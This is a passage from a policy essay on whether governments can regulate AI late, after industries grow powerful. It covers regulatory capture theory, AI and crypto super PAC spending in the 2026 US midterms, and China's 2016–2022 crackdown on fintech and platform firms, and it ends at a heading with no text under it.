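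By this measure, frontier AI developers have plenty of money but little else. They employ few people for companies of their value, and most of those people live in a few cities. In a March 2026 NBC News poll, 57% of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). Data centres might widen the developers' geographic coverage by bringing construction work and business for local suppliers to places far from San Francisco, so it matters a good deal whether voters like having them nearby.

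Callander also expects politics to keep industries tied to their early technology. The first firms to succeed in the market are also the first to acquire political influence. If a newcomer threatens to overtake them with a different technical approach, they can lobby for standards that favour their own. Newcomers anticipate this and copy the established approach, so nobody explores the alternatives. A safer way of building AI models, if found late, could therefore face a political obstacle as well as a commercial one. Callander considers this kind of lock-in a pure loss. When an industry instead keeps a technology because long practice has made it good at using it, society at least benefits from that skill.

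### Capture can start early

Callander's argument draws on the economist Mancur Olson, who held that organised groups decide political outcomes more than public opinion does. In an invented example, a safety rule would save ten million people $10 each and cost five firms $15 million each. The rule is worth having, because it saves $100 million and costs $75 million. But each firm would spend millions to stop it, while hardly anyone would write to a politician to save $10.

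The economist George Stigler concluded in 1971 that an industry generally acquires its own regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (quoted in Dickinson, *Law Proofing the Future*, 2026). Economists call this regulatory capture, meaning that the regulator or lawmaker comes to serve the industry it oversees.

Dickinson uses capture theory to argue against early rules. Legislators who write a law for one new technology depend on interest groups for information and support, so companies like Google and Facebook are likely to shape the rules meant to constrain them. The rules then protect those companies from competitors. Dickinson would rather apply general law, such as the law of fraud and negligence, to new technologies because technology companies didn't design it for themselves.

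Capture theory alone is therefore not a reason to regulate early. Callander's argument also depends on the industry being weaker at the start, which is only partly true of AI. OpenAI and Anthropic were small when they began, but Google and Meta already had large lobbying operations before either sold a chatbot.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) doubts that AI firms are the main danger, noting that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to keep out competitors in recent decades. Lawyers, teachers, media companies and the healthcare industry all have work to protect from AI, and any of them might try to capture a central AI regulator. The public would then get too many restrictions, or the wrong ones, whereas Callander worries about too few.

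### What a blocked withdrawal costs

The previous section's example roughly shows how much blocking power matters. In that example, a technology yielded 10 a period and had a 0.2 probability of also doing 60 in damage. Releasing it was worth 6 if the government could always withdraw it.

Now suppose that, when the technology proves harmful, the industry blocks withdrawal with probability q. Society then suffers a second period worth 10 − 60 = −50. The chance of this is 0.2 × q, so the expected loss is 10q and release is worth

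6 − 10q.

Release is better than a permanent refusal only when q is below 0.6. If the truth would become clear with time alone, waiting is worth 8, which is better than release for any value of q.

On those numbers, a government could tolerate quite a strong industry, but not if the possible harm were much greater. With damage of 80 a period, release is worth 2 − 14q, where q is the chance that a withdrawal is blocked, so its value falls to zero when that chance reaches one in seven.

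Callander's argument implies that q rises as the industry grows, which strengthens the case for small trials. Assume again that the trial on a tenth of users reveals the truth. If the industry can then do no more than keep the technology in use by that tenth, the trial is worth 7.8 − q, which is positive even if the industry always wins. If the industry could force a full release despite a bad result, the trial would be worth only 7.8 − 10q.

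Nobody has measured q for AI. The best available evidence comes from legislative elections that the industry tried to sway and from studies of how it influences officials.

### The crypto industry's example

Callander calls the cryptocurrency industry an alarming example of the problem, because it turned its high market value into the largest political contributions of the 2024 US elections. The biggest funders of its main super PAC, Fairshake, include the crypto exchange Coinbase and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (Political Bytes, 2026). *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* (Piper, 2026) reports that in 2024 Fairshake spent $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, $10 million against the Senate candidate Katie Porter and $2 million against Representative Jamaal Bowman, and that all three lost. GZERO Media credits Fairshake with helping to elect more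 than 50 candidates.

That record makes the money look more powerful than it was. According to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), Fairshake gave many smaller sums to candidates who were going to win anyway. This rewards the industry's friends and produces a high success rate. In 2026, Fairshake's side won all 74 races where it was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races. About half of the $154.5 million it spent went to the losing side.

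Brown ran again in Ohio in 2026 and won, although the crypto industry spent $64 million to keep him out of the Senate. Much besides the spending had changed since 2024, so the two races are only loosely comparable, but his win weakens Fairshake's claim that it had removed him that year. The industry was also slower to get legislation passed than to influence elections. The CLARITY Act on the structure of crypto markets, a bill it badly wanted, was still pending in the Senate in May 2026 after millions of dollars of lobbying.

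Still, Fairshake may have gained a good deal from 2024 without deciding many races. White attributes much of Fairshake's leverage in Congress to lawmakers' fear of it. A senator who believes that opposing crypto ended Brown's career may vote with the industry, whether or not that belief is correct. That fear should have faded somewhat after Brown's return.

### AI money in the 2026 midterms

The AI industry copied crypto's method of influencing elections through super PACs. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national standard for AI. Its main funders are the two founders of Andreessen Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, who together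 gave the same amount.

A rival network, Public First, supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million to the network's affiliated nonprofit, Axios reported in *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). According to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), Anthropic stipulated that its money could not go to elections, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave the network $1 million.

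By late June, Rogelberg reported, groups that favour stronger regulation had spent nearly $28 million and their opponents $22 million. Callander's argument is about an industry that uses its power to resist control, but here the groups favouring regulation spent more. A follower of Stigler would still suspect self-interest, since a leading developer might support safety rules that it can meet more easily than its competitors can. The spending totals are compatible with either self-interest or a sincere concern for safety.

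The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator and co-author of the RAISE Act, a state AI safety law. Bores ran in the June Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, or $19 million including other groups that support AI safety. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who told the companies behind the two networks, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you." After his win, Lasher promised to pursue the same agenda on AI regulation as Bores.

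Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, dismissed attempts to present the result as a success for regulation. "You only need to spin when you don't succeed," he said in a news report that the advocacy group Encode reposted. But it is hard to credit Leading the Future with the result. Lasher was the expected winner and had $10 million of support from former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Bores was far from the front of the field until Leading the Future singled him out, and Weigel (2025) observed at the time, in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, that the attack helped his campaign.

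Rogelberg reports that Kovacevich sees such spending as partly a signal to other politicians. A state legislator thinking of sponsoring an AI bill now knows that it could attract $8 million of hostile advertising, but also that Bores attracted even more money in support. The spending could be deterring legislators from introducing bills, and election results would not show this.

After the primaries, Leading the Future became cautious. By 26 October it had spent only $7.4 million on general-election races, though its network had $34 million in cash, according to The Intercept's analysis of campaign filings, cited by Sataua. Sledge reported from the same analysis that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future's largest spending on a competitive race was in South Carolina, where its Republican arm and a super PAC that promotes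 data centres spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham for the Senate. Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won 51.1% to 46.7%.

On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms*). Data centres were the industry's best chance of gaining what Callander calls coverage, but they made it unpopular in places that might otherwise have had little reason to think about AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

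However, party seems to explain the election results better than AI policy does. Democrats won control of Congress, and most of the AI-backed candidates who lost close races were Republicans. Gioino (2026) reported in *'This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics'* that wealthy donors from other industries also did badly. In Florida's 25th District, Public First, from the safety camp, spent about $857,000 supporting the Republican. Leading the Future, from the light-regulation camp, spent about $260,000 supporting the Democrat, who won.

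The ballot measures are better evidence of a backlash, because voters were deciding on the data centres rather than on a candidate with a party label. But a person who opposes a data centre next door because of its demands on local power and land may have no opinion about how governments should test frontier models.

### Why the spending figures differ

Published totals for the AI industry's political money vary several-fold, mostly because they count different things. CNBC (2026) counted only what the two largest networks had spent by the end of June. *Tracking Big Tech's AI Super PACs* (2026), by the campaign group Tech Oversight, counted money raised as well as money spent. Citation Needed's *Beneficiaries*, on White's tracking site, counted everything that people and companies in the industry gave to any federal recipient.

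| What the figure covers | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Spending by the two largest AI networks, to the end of June | at least $44 million | CNBC |
| Spending by all AI super PACs on congressional races, to early November | $79 million | Sataua |
| Spending by crypto and AI super PACs together | $250 million | White |
| Money raised by 17 groups, to mid-June | over $237 million | Tech Oversight |
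| Gifts from AI industry sources to 851 federal recipients | over $207 million | Citation Needed |

The $250 million figure appeared in many headlines about AI, but $170 million of it was crypto money. The $207 million total includes $42 million for Donald Trump and $23.8 million for Fairshake, which campaigns about crypto. Totals can differ even for a single race. In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026), White counts nearly $4.1 million for South Carolina, while Sataua counts $4.8 million.

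Crypto also accounts for most of the money spent on losing campaigns. White found that the two industries had backed the losing side in nine of the first twelve competitive races to be called, at a cost of $74.7 million. The crypto industry spent more than $64 million of that in Ohio. AI groups also lost most of their close races, but they had spent far less on them.

These totals leave out some of the money. Leading the Future announced in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Its three super PACs had reported $75.8 million by the summer, according to Citation Needed. Part of the gap may come from Build American AI, an affiliated nonprofit that doesn't have to disclose its donors.

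The industry's reserves may matter as much to its ability to block a law as the $79 million it spent. Politicians respond to what a super PAC might do to them in the next election, and Leading the Future still had just over $20 million when the last one ended.

### Influence that voters don't see

Political scientists explain why rich industries win some fights and lose others by how much the public cares about the issue, which they call its salience. "Business power goes down as political salience goes up," wrote Culpepper (2012) in *Business Power and Democratic Politics*. Politicians risk their seats if they side with an unpopular industry while voters are paying attention. On issues voters ignore, politicians rely on people who know the subject, and those people often work for the industry.

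The US Chamber of Commerce is one of the country's biggest spenders on lobbying, but it has tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side. The political scientist Mark Smith found this by examining more than two thousand issues on which the Chamber took a position, American Affairs reports. Voters often notice the issues on which all of business agrees.

Piper applies the same reasoning to super PACs, arguing that Fairshake succeeded in 2024 because few voters think about crypto, whereas Americans are beginning to care intensely about AI. Piper wrote this in June 2026, before Fairshake's defeats in November. Crypto's obscurity evidently didn't prevent those defeats, so an issue's salience can't fully explain whether a super PAC succeeds. Voters may also notice large sums of outside money. Industry spending had already made AI a more visible issue, according to Axios' *AI money finds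 resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

If Culpepper is right, the AI industry should do better away from elections, and it is spending money there. OpenAI and Anthropic set records for lobbying by AI companies in the first quarter of 2026, Political Bytes reports. Meta has also paid for campaigns in less prominent races. A super PAC it backs spent more than $1.2 million on state-level primaries in Texas, according to the Texas Tribune (2026), including contests for the state legislature, where a modest sum has more effect than in a Senate race.

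For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) asked 17 experts how AI companies might capture US policy on general-purpose AI. Agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems and solutions officials consider, came up in 15 of the interviews. Advocacy, such as lobbying, came up in 13, influence over academic research in 10, and management of the information that reaches officials in nine. The media came up in seven, as did the prestige of AI companies, which can incline officials to defer to them.

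These numbers count how many experts mentioned each channel, but don't measure how much influence passes through it. The interviews also predate the AI super PACs. Still, the experts' most common worry was about what happens before anyone drafts a bill. They were mainly concerned that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that overemphasised some goals at the expense of others.

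AI developers may hold quiet power because they know more about their models than officials do. Callander cites work he co-wrote in which a regulator struggles to get firms to reveal what they know about possible harms, especially as competition between the firms increases. Regulators may then have to rely on what the firms choose to tell them.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, November 2026) tested one version of this idea, that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material. US agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule, invite public comments and consider them before issuing the final version. The researchers collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, then used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited.

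Businesses supplied less evidence than most other commenters. At equal length, comments from universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Trade associations, which usually speak for businesses, cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did, so companies may be leaving the detailed legal argument to their trade associations.

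Tran and colleagues conclude that AI companies probably don't gain control of information through public comments alone. But public comments are the most open stage of the process, and companies can also speak to officials privately, testify to Congress and reach the public through the media. Citing more evidence doesn't necessarily mean having more influence, because a company with good access to an agency's staff may not need to cite much. Earlier research that Tran and colleagues review found that businesses had a disproportionate effect on final rules.

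Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, identified 249 instances of mechanisms that they associate with capture. The most frequent were attempts to shape public debate, for example by claiming that regulation stifles innovation, and violations or contentious readings of existing law. The count documents a great deal of effort by the industry, but it doesn't establish how often that effort changed a law. Some of the arguments they list could also be sincere or even correct.

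This suggests that q varies from one decision to another. An AI company would have trouble keeping a model on the market after the model had visibly helped to kill people, because politicians would compete to be seen acting against it. The company would have a much better chance of changing the computing threshold above which a law applies, or the definition of a reportable incident. Few voters would hear about either change, but either could leave the law covering almost nothing, so an industry can get much of what it wants even when the candidates it backs lose elections.

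Callander's race is most dangerous when harms come to light gradually, through research papers and disputed statistics, because a regulator then couldn't count on public anger to overcome the industry's resistance. In a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people, which Rogelberg cites, AI ranked 29th out of 39 issues in importance, although it had risen faster than any other.

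## How did China rein in fintech and platform firms after they had grown?

For most of the 2010s, Chinese technology companies kept regulators away about as well as Callander would expect of a rich industry, even though they cannot fund super PACs. Then, between 2016 and 2022, the Chinese state shut down an entire branch of online finance, stopped what would have been the world's largest share sale, and fined Alibaba and Didi a total of about $4 billion. These cases are the main evidence that a government can let firms grow first and restrain them later.

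### Peer-to-peer lending

Peer-to-peer lending websites let individuals lend to each other without a bank. China's first, PPDai, opened in 2007. It met a need because small private businesses struggled to borrow from the state-owned banks that dominate Chinese banking, which prefer to lend to large state-owned firms, as the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang (2022) explains in *Agility Over Stability*.

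Regulators were pleased with the new online finance firms. Up to 2013, such a business needed no licence and at most had to file some papers, according to Xu, Taylor and Ren in *Wait-and-See or Whack-a-Mole*. In August 2013 the State Council, China's cabinet, endorsed internet finance in two policy documents. The number of lending platforms rose from about 800 at the end of 2013 to 1,575 at the end of 2014, and they arranged loans worth 252.8 billion yuan (about $41 billion) in 2014.

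Lending platforms officially only introduced lenders to borrowers, so existing financial rules didn't cover them and no regulator clearly had authority over them. But many platforms guaranteed loans or ran Ponzi schemes, pooling savers' money and paying earlier investors with later investors' deposits. The operators of one platform, Hengjin Lending, ran off within a day of its launch. By the end of 2015, 1,263 platforms had failed or become involved in fraud. Ten ministries and agencies had issued joint guidance that July, but it still called for "moderately relaxed" policies and consisted mostly of principles.

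Then Ezubao, one of the largest platforms, turned out to be a Ponzi scheme. More than 900,000 people lost almost 50 billion yuan (about $7.6 billion), and protests broke out in 34 cities, Zhang reports. In April 2016 the State Council convened 14 ministries and commissions and launched a one-year clean-up. In August regulators barred platforms from guaranteeing loans. This hurt even honest platforms, because savers didn't trust those without guarantees. By the end of the year the police had handled more than 1,400 internet finance cases.

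The clean-up was meant to take one year but took more than four. Officials missed their first deadline, in March 2017, and another in June 2018. Platforms were supposed to register locally, but Xu and colleagues found that local financial offices avoided registering them, presumably because an office that accepted a platform would be responsible for it. A second wave of defaults followed in 2018. In November 2019 regulators gave the remaining lenders two years to leave the business unless they could meet strict capital requirements, according to The China Project's *Beijing is going to restrain Ant, not kill it*. The platforms were gone before the two years were up. Zhang writes that regulators had all but closed the industry by the end of 2020. Xu and colleagues date the official announcement of the platforms' disappearance to November 2021, but the report they cite is from 2020, which fits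 Zhang's account.

By one official assessment, investors lost $115 billion. The state could close the platforms, but it couldn't recover most of that money. The case is also a weak test of whether a government can restrain an entrenched firm, because it involved thousands of mostly small companies, and the public was angry with them after Ezubao. The campaign seems to have been slow more because there were so many companies than because they had influence.

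### Ant Group

Ant was a much more powerful target. It grew out of Alipay, a payment service that held a buyer's money until the goods arrived, so strangers could trade safely on Alibaba's Taobao marketplace. Alipay had no clear legal basis when it began, and Jack Ma said he was prepared to go to jail for it. The central bank, the People's Bank of China, recognised such services in 2010 and licensed Alipay a year later.

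By 2020 Ant also offered loans, insurance and investments. Financial services brought in more than 90% of its revenue in the first half of that year, according to The China Project's *Ant's road to redemption*. But Ant presented itself as a technology company, and dropped the word "Financial" from its name a few months before its planned share sale. Investors typically pay about four times as much for each dollar of a technology company's profit as for a bank's. Presenting itself as a technology company also helped Ant avoid the rules that make banks hold capital against their loans.

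Ant found and assessed the borrowers, while partner banks supplied about 98% of the money. If a borrower repaid none of a 100-yuan loan, the bank lost 98 yuan and Ant lost 2, although Ant could take half or more of the interest on loans that went well. This gave Ant a reason to take too many risks, a problem economists call moral hazard. Regulators eventually proposed that online lenders supply at least 30% of each joint loan. Ant would then lose 30 yuan in the same default, and would need fifteen times as much of its own money to support the same lending. The China Project estimated that Ant would have to raise nearly $22 billion.

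The central bank had worried about companies like Ant for years, because it would have to rescue the financial system if one of them failed. In an interview with The Wire China, Zhang traces this concern to scandals at two private financial groups, Anbang and Tomorrow. The central bank began drafting stricter rules in 2018 and issued several more in the summer of 2020. Meanwhile, the securities regulator was fast-tracking Ant's listing, which would bring prestige to Shanghai's new technology exchange, the STAR Market.

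In a speech in Shanghai on 24 October 2020, Ma accused state banks of a "pawn shop" mentality and called the Basel Accords, the international agreements on bank regulation, a "club for the elderly". Zhang interprets the speech as a last attempt to lobby against the coming rules. It reportedly infuriated senior leaders. On 31 October a committee under Vice Premier Liu He decided that all financial businesses of the same kind should face the same regulation. On 2 November four regulators summoned Ma and published the draft 30% rule. The next day the Shanghai Stock Exchange suspended Ant's listing, citing a change in the regulatory environment. Ant had expected the listing to raise about $35 billion and value the company above JPMorgan, the largest US bank.

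In December regulators told Ant to separate payments from consumer credit, hold capital against its lending, and reorganise as a financial holding company, which would put the whole group under financial supervision. Ant moved slowly, so regulators summoned it again in April 2021 and issued stricter instructions. Ma later gave up control, leaving no shareholder able to control Ant alone. In July 2023 the authorities fined Ant about 7.1 billion yuan (just under $1 billion).

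Regulators thus acted after Ant had become enormous but before the financial collapse they feared. Their timing also helped because Ant still needed the consent of Shanghai's state-run exchange to list there. Ant would have been harder to stop after it had raised the money.

### Alibaba and Didi

The case against Alibaba began in 2015, when a competitor, the online retailer JD.com, complained to the antitrust authorities that Alibaba was making merchants "choose one from two", meaning they could sell on Alibaba's platform or a rival's, but not both. For five years officials relied only on weaker laws on unfair competition and e-commerce, whose maximum fines were so low that companies paid them and carried on.

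On 24 December 2020 the State Administration for Market Regulation, the national antitrust authority, opened a formal investigation of Alibaba. On 10 April 2021 it fined the company almost $2.8 billion. Investigations of dominant companies had previously taken years, but this one took less than four months. Alibaba thanked the regulator and promised to comply. The regulator also sent it sixteen non-binding requests, on matters from data protection to the treatment of merchants. Four ministries then summoned 34 technology companies and gave them a month to end similar practices. All 34 companies publicly promised to obey.

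Didi, China's largest ride-hailing company, came into conflict with a different regulator, the Cyberspace Administration. The agency had reportedly urged Didi to review its data security before selling shares in the United States, but the company listed in New York on 30 June 2021. The agency announced an investigation two days later and had Didi's main app removed from Chinese app stores. It eventually removed 26 of the company's apps, according to the South China Morning Post's *China fines Didi Global US$1.2 billion, ends year-long probe*. By the end of the year Didi had said it would leave the New York exchange, and it gave formal notice in May 2022, Compliance Week reported.

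On 21 July 2022, the Cyberspace Administration of China fined Didi 8.026 billion yuan for collecting customers' information illegally since 2015 and handling data in ways that endangered national security. The decision, translated in DigiChina's *Chinese Authorities Announce $1.2B Fine in DiDi Case, Describe ‘Despicable’ Data Abuses* (2022), also fined Didi's chief executive and president 1 million yuan each. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *Cyberspace Administration of China Issues Statement on Didi’s $1.2B Fines* (2022), calculated that the company's fine exceeded 4% of its annual revenue, close to the 5% maximum under China's Personal Information Protection Law.

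That law took effect in November 2021, four months after the investigation opened. According to DW's *China fines Didi $1.2 billion* (2022), the agency found violations over seven years, so most of them came before the law, which covered only the last few months. An independent court would probably have asked how much of the fine was for violations in each period. Didi said it fully accepted the decision.

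### Why regulators had held back

The long delay before these actions was partly deliberate. China's growth slowed after the 2008 financial crisis, and its leaders hoped that online platforms would create jobs and encourage consumer spending. In 2015 the State Council adopted "Internet Plus", a plan to bring digital technology into traditional industries. According to The Wire China's interview, Pony Ma, the founder of the technology company Tencent, had proposed the idea. In its annual reports from 2018 to 2020, the government called for "tolerant and cautious" regulation of platforms, in Zhang's translation. The 2020 report appeared in May, five months before Jack Ma's speech.

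Local governments also had reasons to protect the companies. They competed to attract technology businesses, and a company licensed in one place could often operate everywhere. Ant, for example, lent to people across China under licences from Chongqing, a city with fairly liberal rules. Chongqing could benefit from hosting Ant while borrowers and banks elsewhere bore much of the risk. In a review of Zhang's later book, *High Wire*, Yan (2025) lists this local protectionism among the main reasons for weak enforcement.

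Responsibility in Beijing was divided too. Until 2018, three bodies enforced antitrust law, as Yukyung Yeo points out in another review of *High Wire*. Rivalries persisted after the government merged them.

An unusual legal structure, the variable interest entity (VIE), kept mergers out of regulators' view. China restricts foreign investment in internet companies, so those that wanted foreign money typically set up a holding company in a tax haven such as the Cayman Islands and sold shares in it. The holding company's Chinese subsidiary then signed contracts that entitled it to the profits of a separate company that ran the business in China. This let foreign investors share in the profits without owning the business.

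China's antitrust authority reviewed no mergers involving variable interest entities (VIEs) until April 2020, because the legality of VIEs was unsettled and a review might have seemed to approve them. Alibaba and Tencent made hundreds of acquisitions without notifying the authority. When it later examined old deals, it could fine a company at most 500,000 yuan (under $80,000) for each one it had failed to report, and Zhang found that it had reversed none of them. In 2021, however, it did require Tencent's music business to give up exclusive contracts with record labels as a condition on a 2016 merger.

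The companies also worked hard to keep the rules lenient. They hired former officials, funded academics who advised the government, and let politically connected families and state funds invest early. In 2014 one analyst said it would take "a seismic effort to topple an Alibaba", because the company had so many allies in the ministries. The E-Commerce Law of 2018 took five years to pass, while a cybersecurity law that the leadership wanted passed quickly took one year. Technology companies sent their objections to early drafts of the E-Commerce Law as high as President Xi Jinping, and lawmakers dropped or weakened many of the stricter duties.

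Chinese companies did have considerable power to block regulation while the leadership favoured growth. In the terms of the earlier example, q, the probability that an industry blocks action against it, was high for years and then fell sharply within a few weeks, although Ant was no smaller on 3 November than it had been on 24 October. The companies' power rested largely on the goodwill of a few leaders, who could withdraw it at once, whereas in Callander's account an industry's power rests on votes and money, which change slowly.

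### Zhang's "dynamic pyramid"

In *High Wire* (2024), Zhang explains these sudden changes with her dynamic pyramid model, which describes Chinese regulation as hierarchical in its organisation, volatile in its process and fragile in its results. She told Tech Policy Press, in *How China Regulates Tech*, that she wanted a framework that would outlast particular laws, because both the laws and the intensity of enforcement keep changing in China.

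Top leaders rank above regulators, followed by companies and then the consumers, merchants and workers who use the platforms. Regulators depend on their superiors for promotion, so when the leaders want growth, an official who punishes a successful company takes a personal risk for little reward. Xi's anti-corruption campaign made officials even more reluctant to take the initiative. People at the bottom have few ways to complain, because the state censors the media and local governments break up drivers' attempts to organise. The leaders are generalists who rely on reports from below, so they often hear of a problem only once it has become a crisis.

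When the leaders do demand action, the same dependence makes regulators severe. Each agency wants to show its loyalty and gain powers before its rivals do. In January 2021, for example, the central bank proposed rules that mentioned breaking up online payment companies. It had no authority to enforce antitrust law, and the law didn't allow anyone to break up a company for abusing its dominance. Little stops an agency from going too far, since companies seldom sue and courts seldom intervene.

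The results are fragile because investors cannot tell how far the campaign will go. They sell their shares and stop funding new companies, the economy suffers, and the leaders tell regulators to ease off. Yan says the 2020–2022 crackdown ended about 18 months after it began. Officials who have seen the damage then hesitate to act, so new problems build up and the cycle can start again. Yeo describes another loop, in which the state treats the loss of confidence as a reason to intervene even more.

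Zhang's model explains how the crackdown unfolded better than why it began when it did. Zhang puts much weight on leaders not knowing about problems below them, but China's leaders knew a good deal about the dangers of online finance. Ezubao's victims had protested in 2016, and in 2017 the government set up a committee, partly to stop financial innovations from escaping regulation, which later acted against Ant. Yet the leadership was still asking for tolerance in May 2020. It can't have learned much about financial risk from Ma's speech that the central bank didn't already know. But the speech publicly challenged the regulators' authority, which Zhang calls a taboo.

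The China specialists Barry Naughton and Jude Blanchette argue that the campaign mainly gave officials a chance to show loyalty and competence before the Communist Party's 2022 congress. More sympathetic observers think China was catching up with Western efforts to control monopolies. Zhang finds some truth in both views. The motive matters to anyone who hopes to rely on late intervention. Leaders who acted because of the risk might do the same for another dangerous technology, but if they acted because a billionaire had embarrassed them, a company that hadn't offended them might have escaped. The campaign against peer-to-peer lending supports the risk explanation, since it followed a fraud and no famous founder had offended anyone, though it began only after people had lost their savings.

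### What made late action possible

China's central bank had been trying to restrain Ant for two years, but it succeeded only when the country's leadership backed it. In December 2020 the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, named as priorities stronger antitrust enforcement and preventing the "excessive expansion of capital", and other agencies took this as permission to act. A leader in a country with independent courts can also move quickly against a powerful company, as President Trump's directive to Anthropic in June 2026 showed. But a president or prime minister usually has less control over regulators, and none over the judges who may review their decisions.

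The leadership's support also let many agencies act together. Within about a year, financial, antitrust, cybersecurity, transport and labour authorities had all made demands of platform companies. They could do this with small staffs; the antitrust bureau that fined Alibaba, for example, had about 40 officials in 2021, before the government decided to expand it. In the United States, federal agencies and state governments can also pursue the same company at once, as they have done with Google and Facebook. But no single authority can tell them all to start, and some may continue after others have lost interest.

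China's crackdown relied on weak judicial review, which a country with independent courts lacks by definition. Zhang contrasts Alibaba's fine with the antitrust cases that US federal and state authorities brought against Facebook, which a judge dismissed in June 2021. Chinese companies can in theory sue the government, but few do. The authorities could therefore draft a rule on a Monday and cite the changing rules to halt Ant's listing the next day. A US or European court would ask what law allowed this, and might suspend the decision while it considered the question.

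The companies obeyed largely because judicial review was weak, and companies that expect to lose in court have little reason to resist. The state also had cruder means. Yan recalls from research in China that, before the Cyberspace Administration existed, police who wanted immediate control of an online company's office could unplug its broadband connection. This background helps explain Alibaba's gratitude for its fine. With stronger courts, most of this obedience would probably disappear, since a company facing a $2.8 billion fine can afford years of lawyers.

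Even in China, companies that obeyed in public kept lobbying in private. In November 2020 the antitrust authority published draft guidelines that would have made platform companies easier to prosecute. One provision would have let officials skip the difficult step of defining the market that a company dominated. The final version, published in February 2021, dropped that provision and gave companies more ways to justify their conduct. The industry won these changes at the height of the crackdown, while Alibaba was under investigation. As with the quiet influence that Culpepper describes, the industry had more success with technical details than with decisions that drew wide public attention.

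The state also controlled things the companies could not do without. Ant needed permission to list its shares, and Didi needed app stores to reach new customers. Officials could hurt a company immediately by withholding these, and investigate afterwards.

Governments can also apply this kind of pressure where courts are independent, but they usually need a law that authorises it. In 2024 the US Congress ordered ByteDance, the Chinese owner of the video app TikTok, to sell its US business or lose access to American app stores. Shortly before President Biden signed the law, Zhang told The Wire China that US courts had been very reluctant to uphold such restrictions because the constitution protects free speech. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. TikTok had well over 100 million American users by then, but its size did not protect it in court. Still, the US government could not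 have acted within two days and on its own authority, as the Cyberspace Administration did against Didi.

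## What did the Chinese crackdown achieve, and what did it cost?

Chinese regulators wanted the crackdown to make firms obey, but also to reduce financial risk, restore competition between platforms and protect data. DigiChina (2023), a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, asked specialists how far the regulators had succeeded. Rogier Creemers of Leiden University defended the campaign as a "rectification" of an important industry. He said that it had left robotics, semiconductors and biotechnology almost untouched and that the new approach was permanent.

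Zhang, who developed the "dynamic pyramid" model, sees "few, if any, positive outcomes" from the crackdown. In The Strategist's interview *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*, Zhang said the campaign seemed to have strengthened the dominant companies, had failed to attract new ones and had severely damaged investors' confidence. The interviewer put the loss in market value at more than $1 trillion. Zhang's verdict is fairly accurate on competition but less so on finance.

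### Financial risk

The campaign did the most good in online finance. A separate, earlier clean-up had already closed nearly all the peer-to-peer lenders, and Creemers noted that their collapse made regulators very nervous about other online finance. Before its planned listing, Ant owned its fast-growing lending operations outright. Under the new campaign, it had to sell half of them to state companies and settle for 35% of its credit-scoring business, a fellow of the Peterson Institute for International Economics reported in DigiChina's forum. An analyst at the research firm Trivium China cited finance as an example of "decisive change", because banking regulators were now clearly in charge and strict capital requirements had transformed how the industry made money.

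The claim that these changes prevented a crisis depends on reasoning about incentives, because nobody can observe a crisis that didn't happen. The reasoning is sound, since a lender that bears more of the loss on bad loans has more reason to turn away risky borrowers. Selling half the lending business to state companies raised capital but is harder to defend as a safety measure, because the state now co-owns a business it has to supervise.

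By contrast, China cleaned up peer-to-peer lending only after savers had lost their money. Their losses correspond to the one period of damage in the earlier example of a technology with unknown harms, which occurs even if the government can always withdraw the technology.

### Competition

Merchants gained a better chance of selling on more than one platform. Six months after fining Alibaba for forcing merchants into exclusive deals, the market regulator fined the food-delivery company Meituan 3.443 billion yuan (about $530 million) for the same practice. A restaurant that can use two platforms has more bargaining power over the fees each one charges.

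But the fines did not end forced exclusivity elsewhere. Trip.com, China's largest online travel company, had pushed some hotels into exclusive deals since 2020, according to the regulator's findings in Wency Chen's *China hits Trip.com with US$765 million antitrust penalty* (2026). It continued after Alibaba paid a record fine for the same practice, and was not punished until 2026. Xinhua's *Antitrust penalty on travel giant underscores China's push for healthier platform economy* (2026) cites data from an association of homestay owners in Yunnan province showing that platforms' commissions rose from 8–10% several years ago to 12–18%. Xinhua is a state news agency and was making the case for punishing Trip.com, but the figures suggest that some small businesses ended up with worse terms.

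The campaign also reduced the platforms' influence over other companies. *Antitrust Platform Tech Regulation and Competition* (Rong, Sokol and colleagues, 2023) records that Tencent cut its stake in JD.com from 17% to 2.3% in December 2021 and that ByteDance disbanded its strategic investment department a month later. Zhang thinks the authorities should have acted much earlier against Alibaba's and Tencent's acquisitions, and now expects that changing the competitive landscape will be "extremely difficult". Collingridge described this kind of economic entrenchment, which can make years of mergers hard to undo even for a government that no company dares to resist.

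### Did start-ups fill the space?

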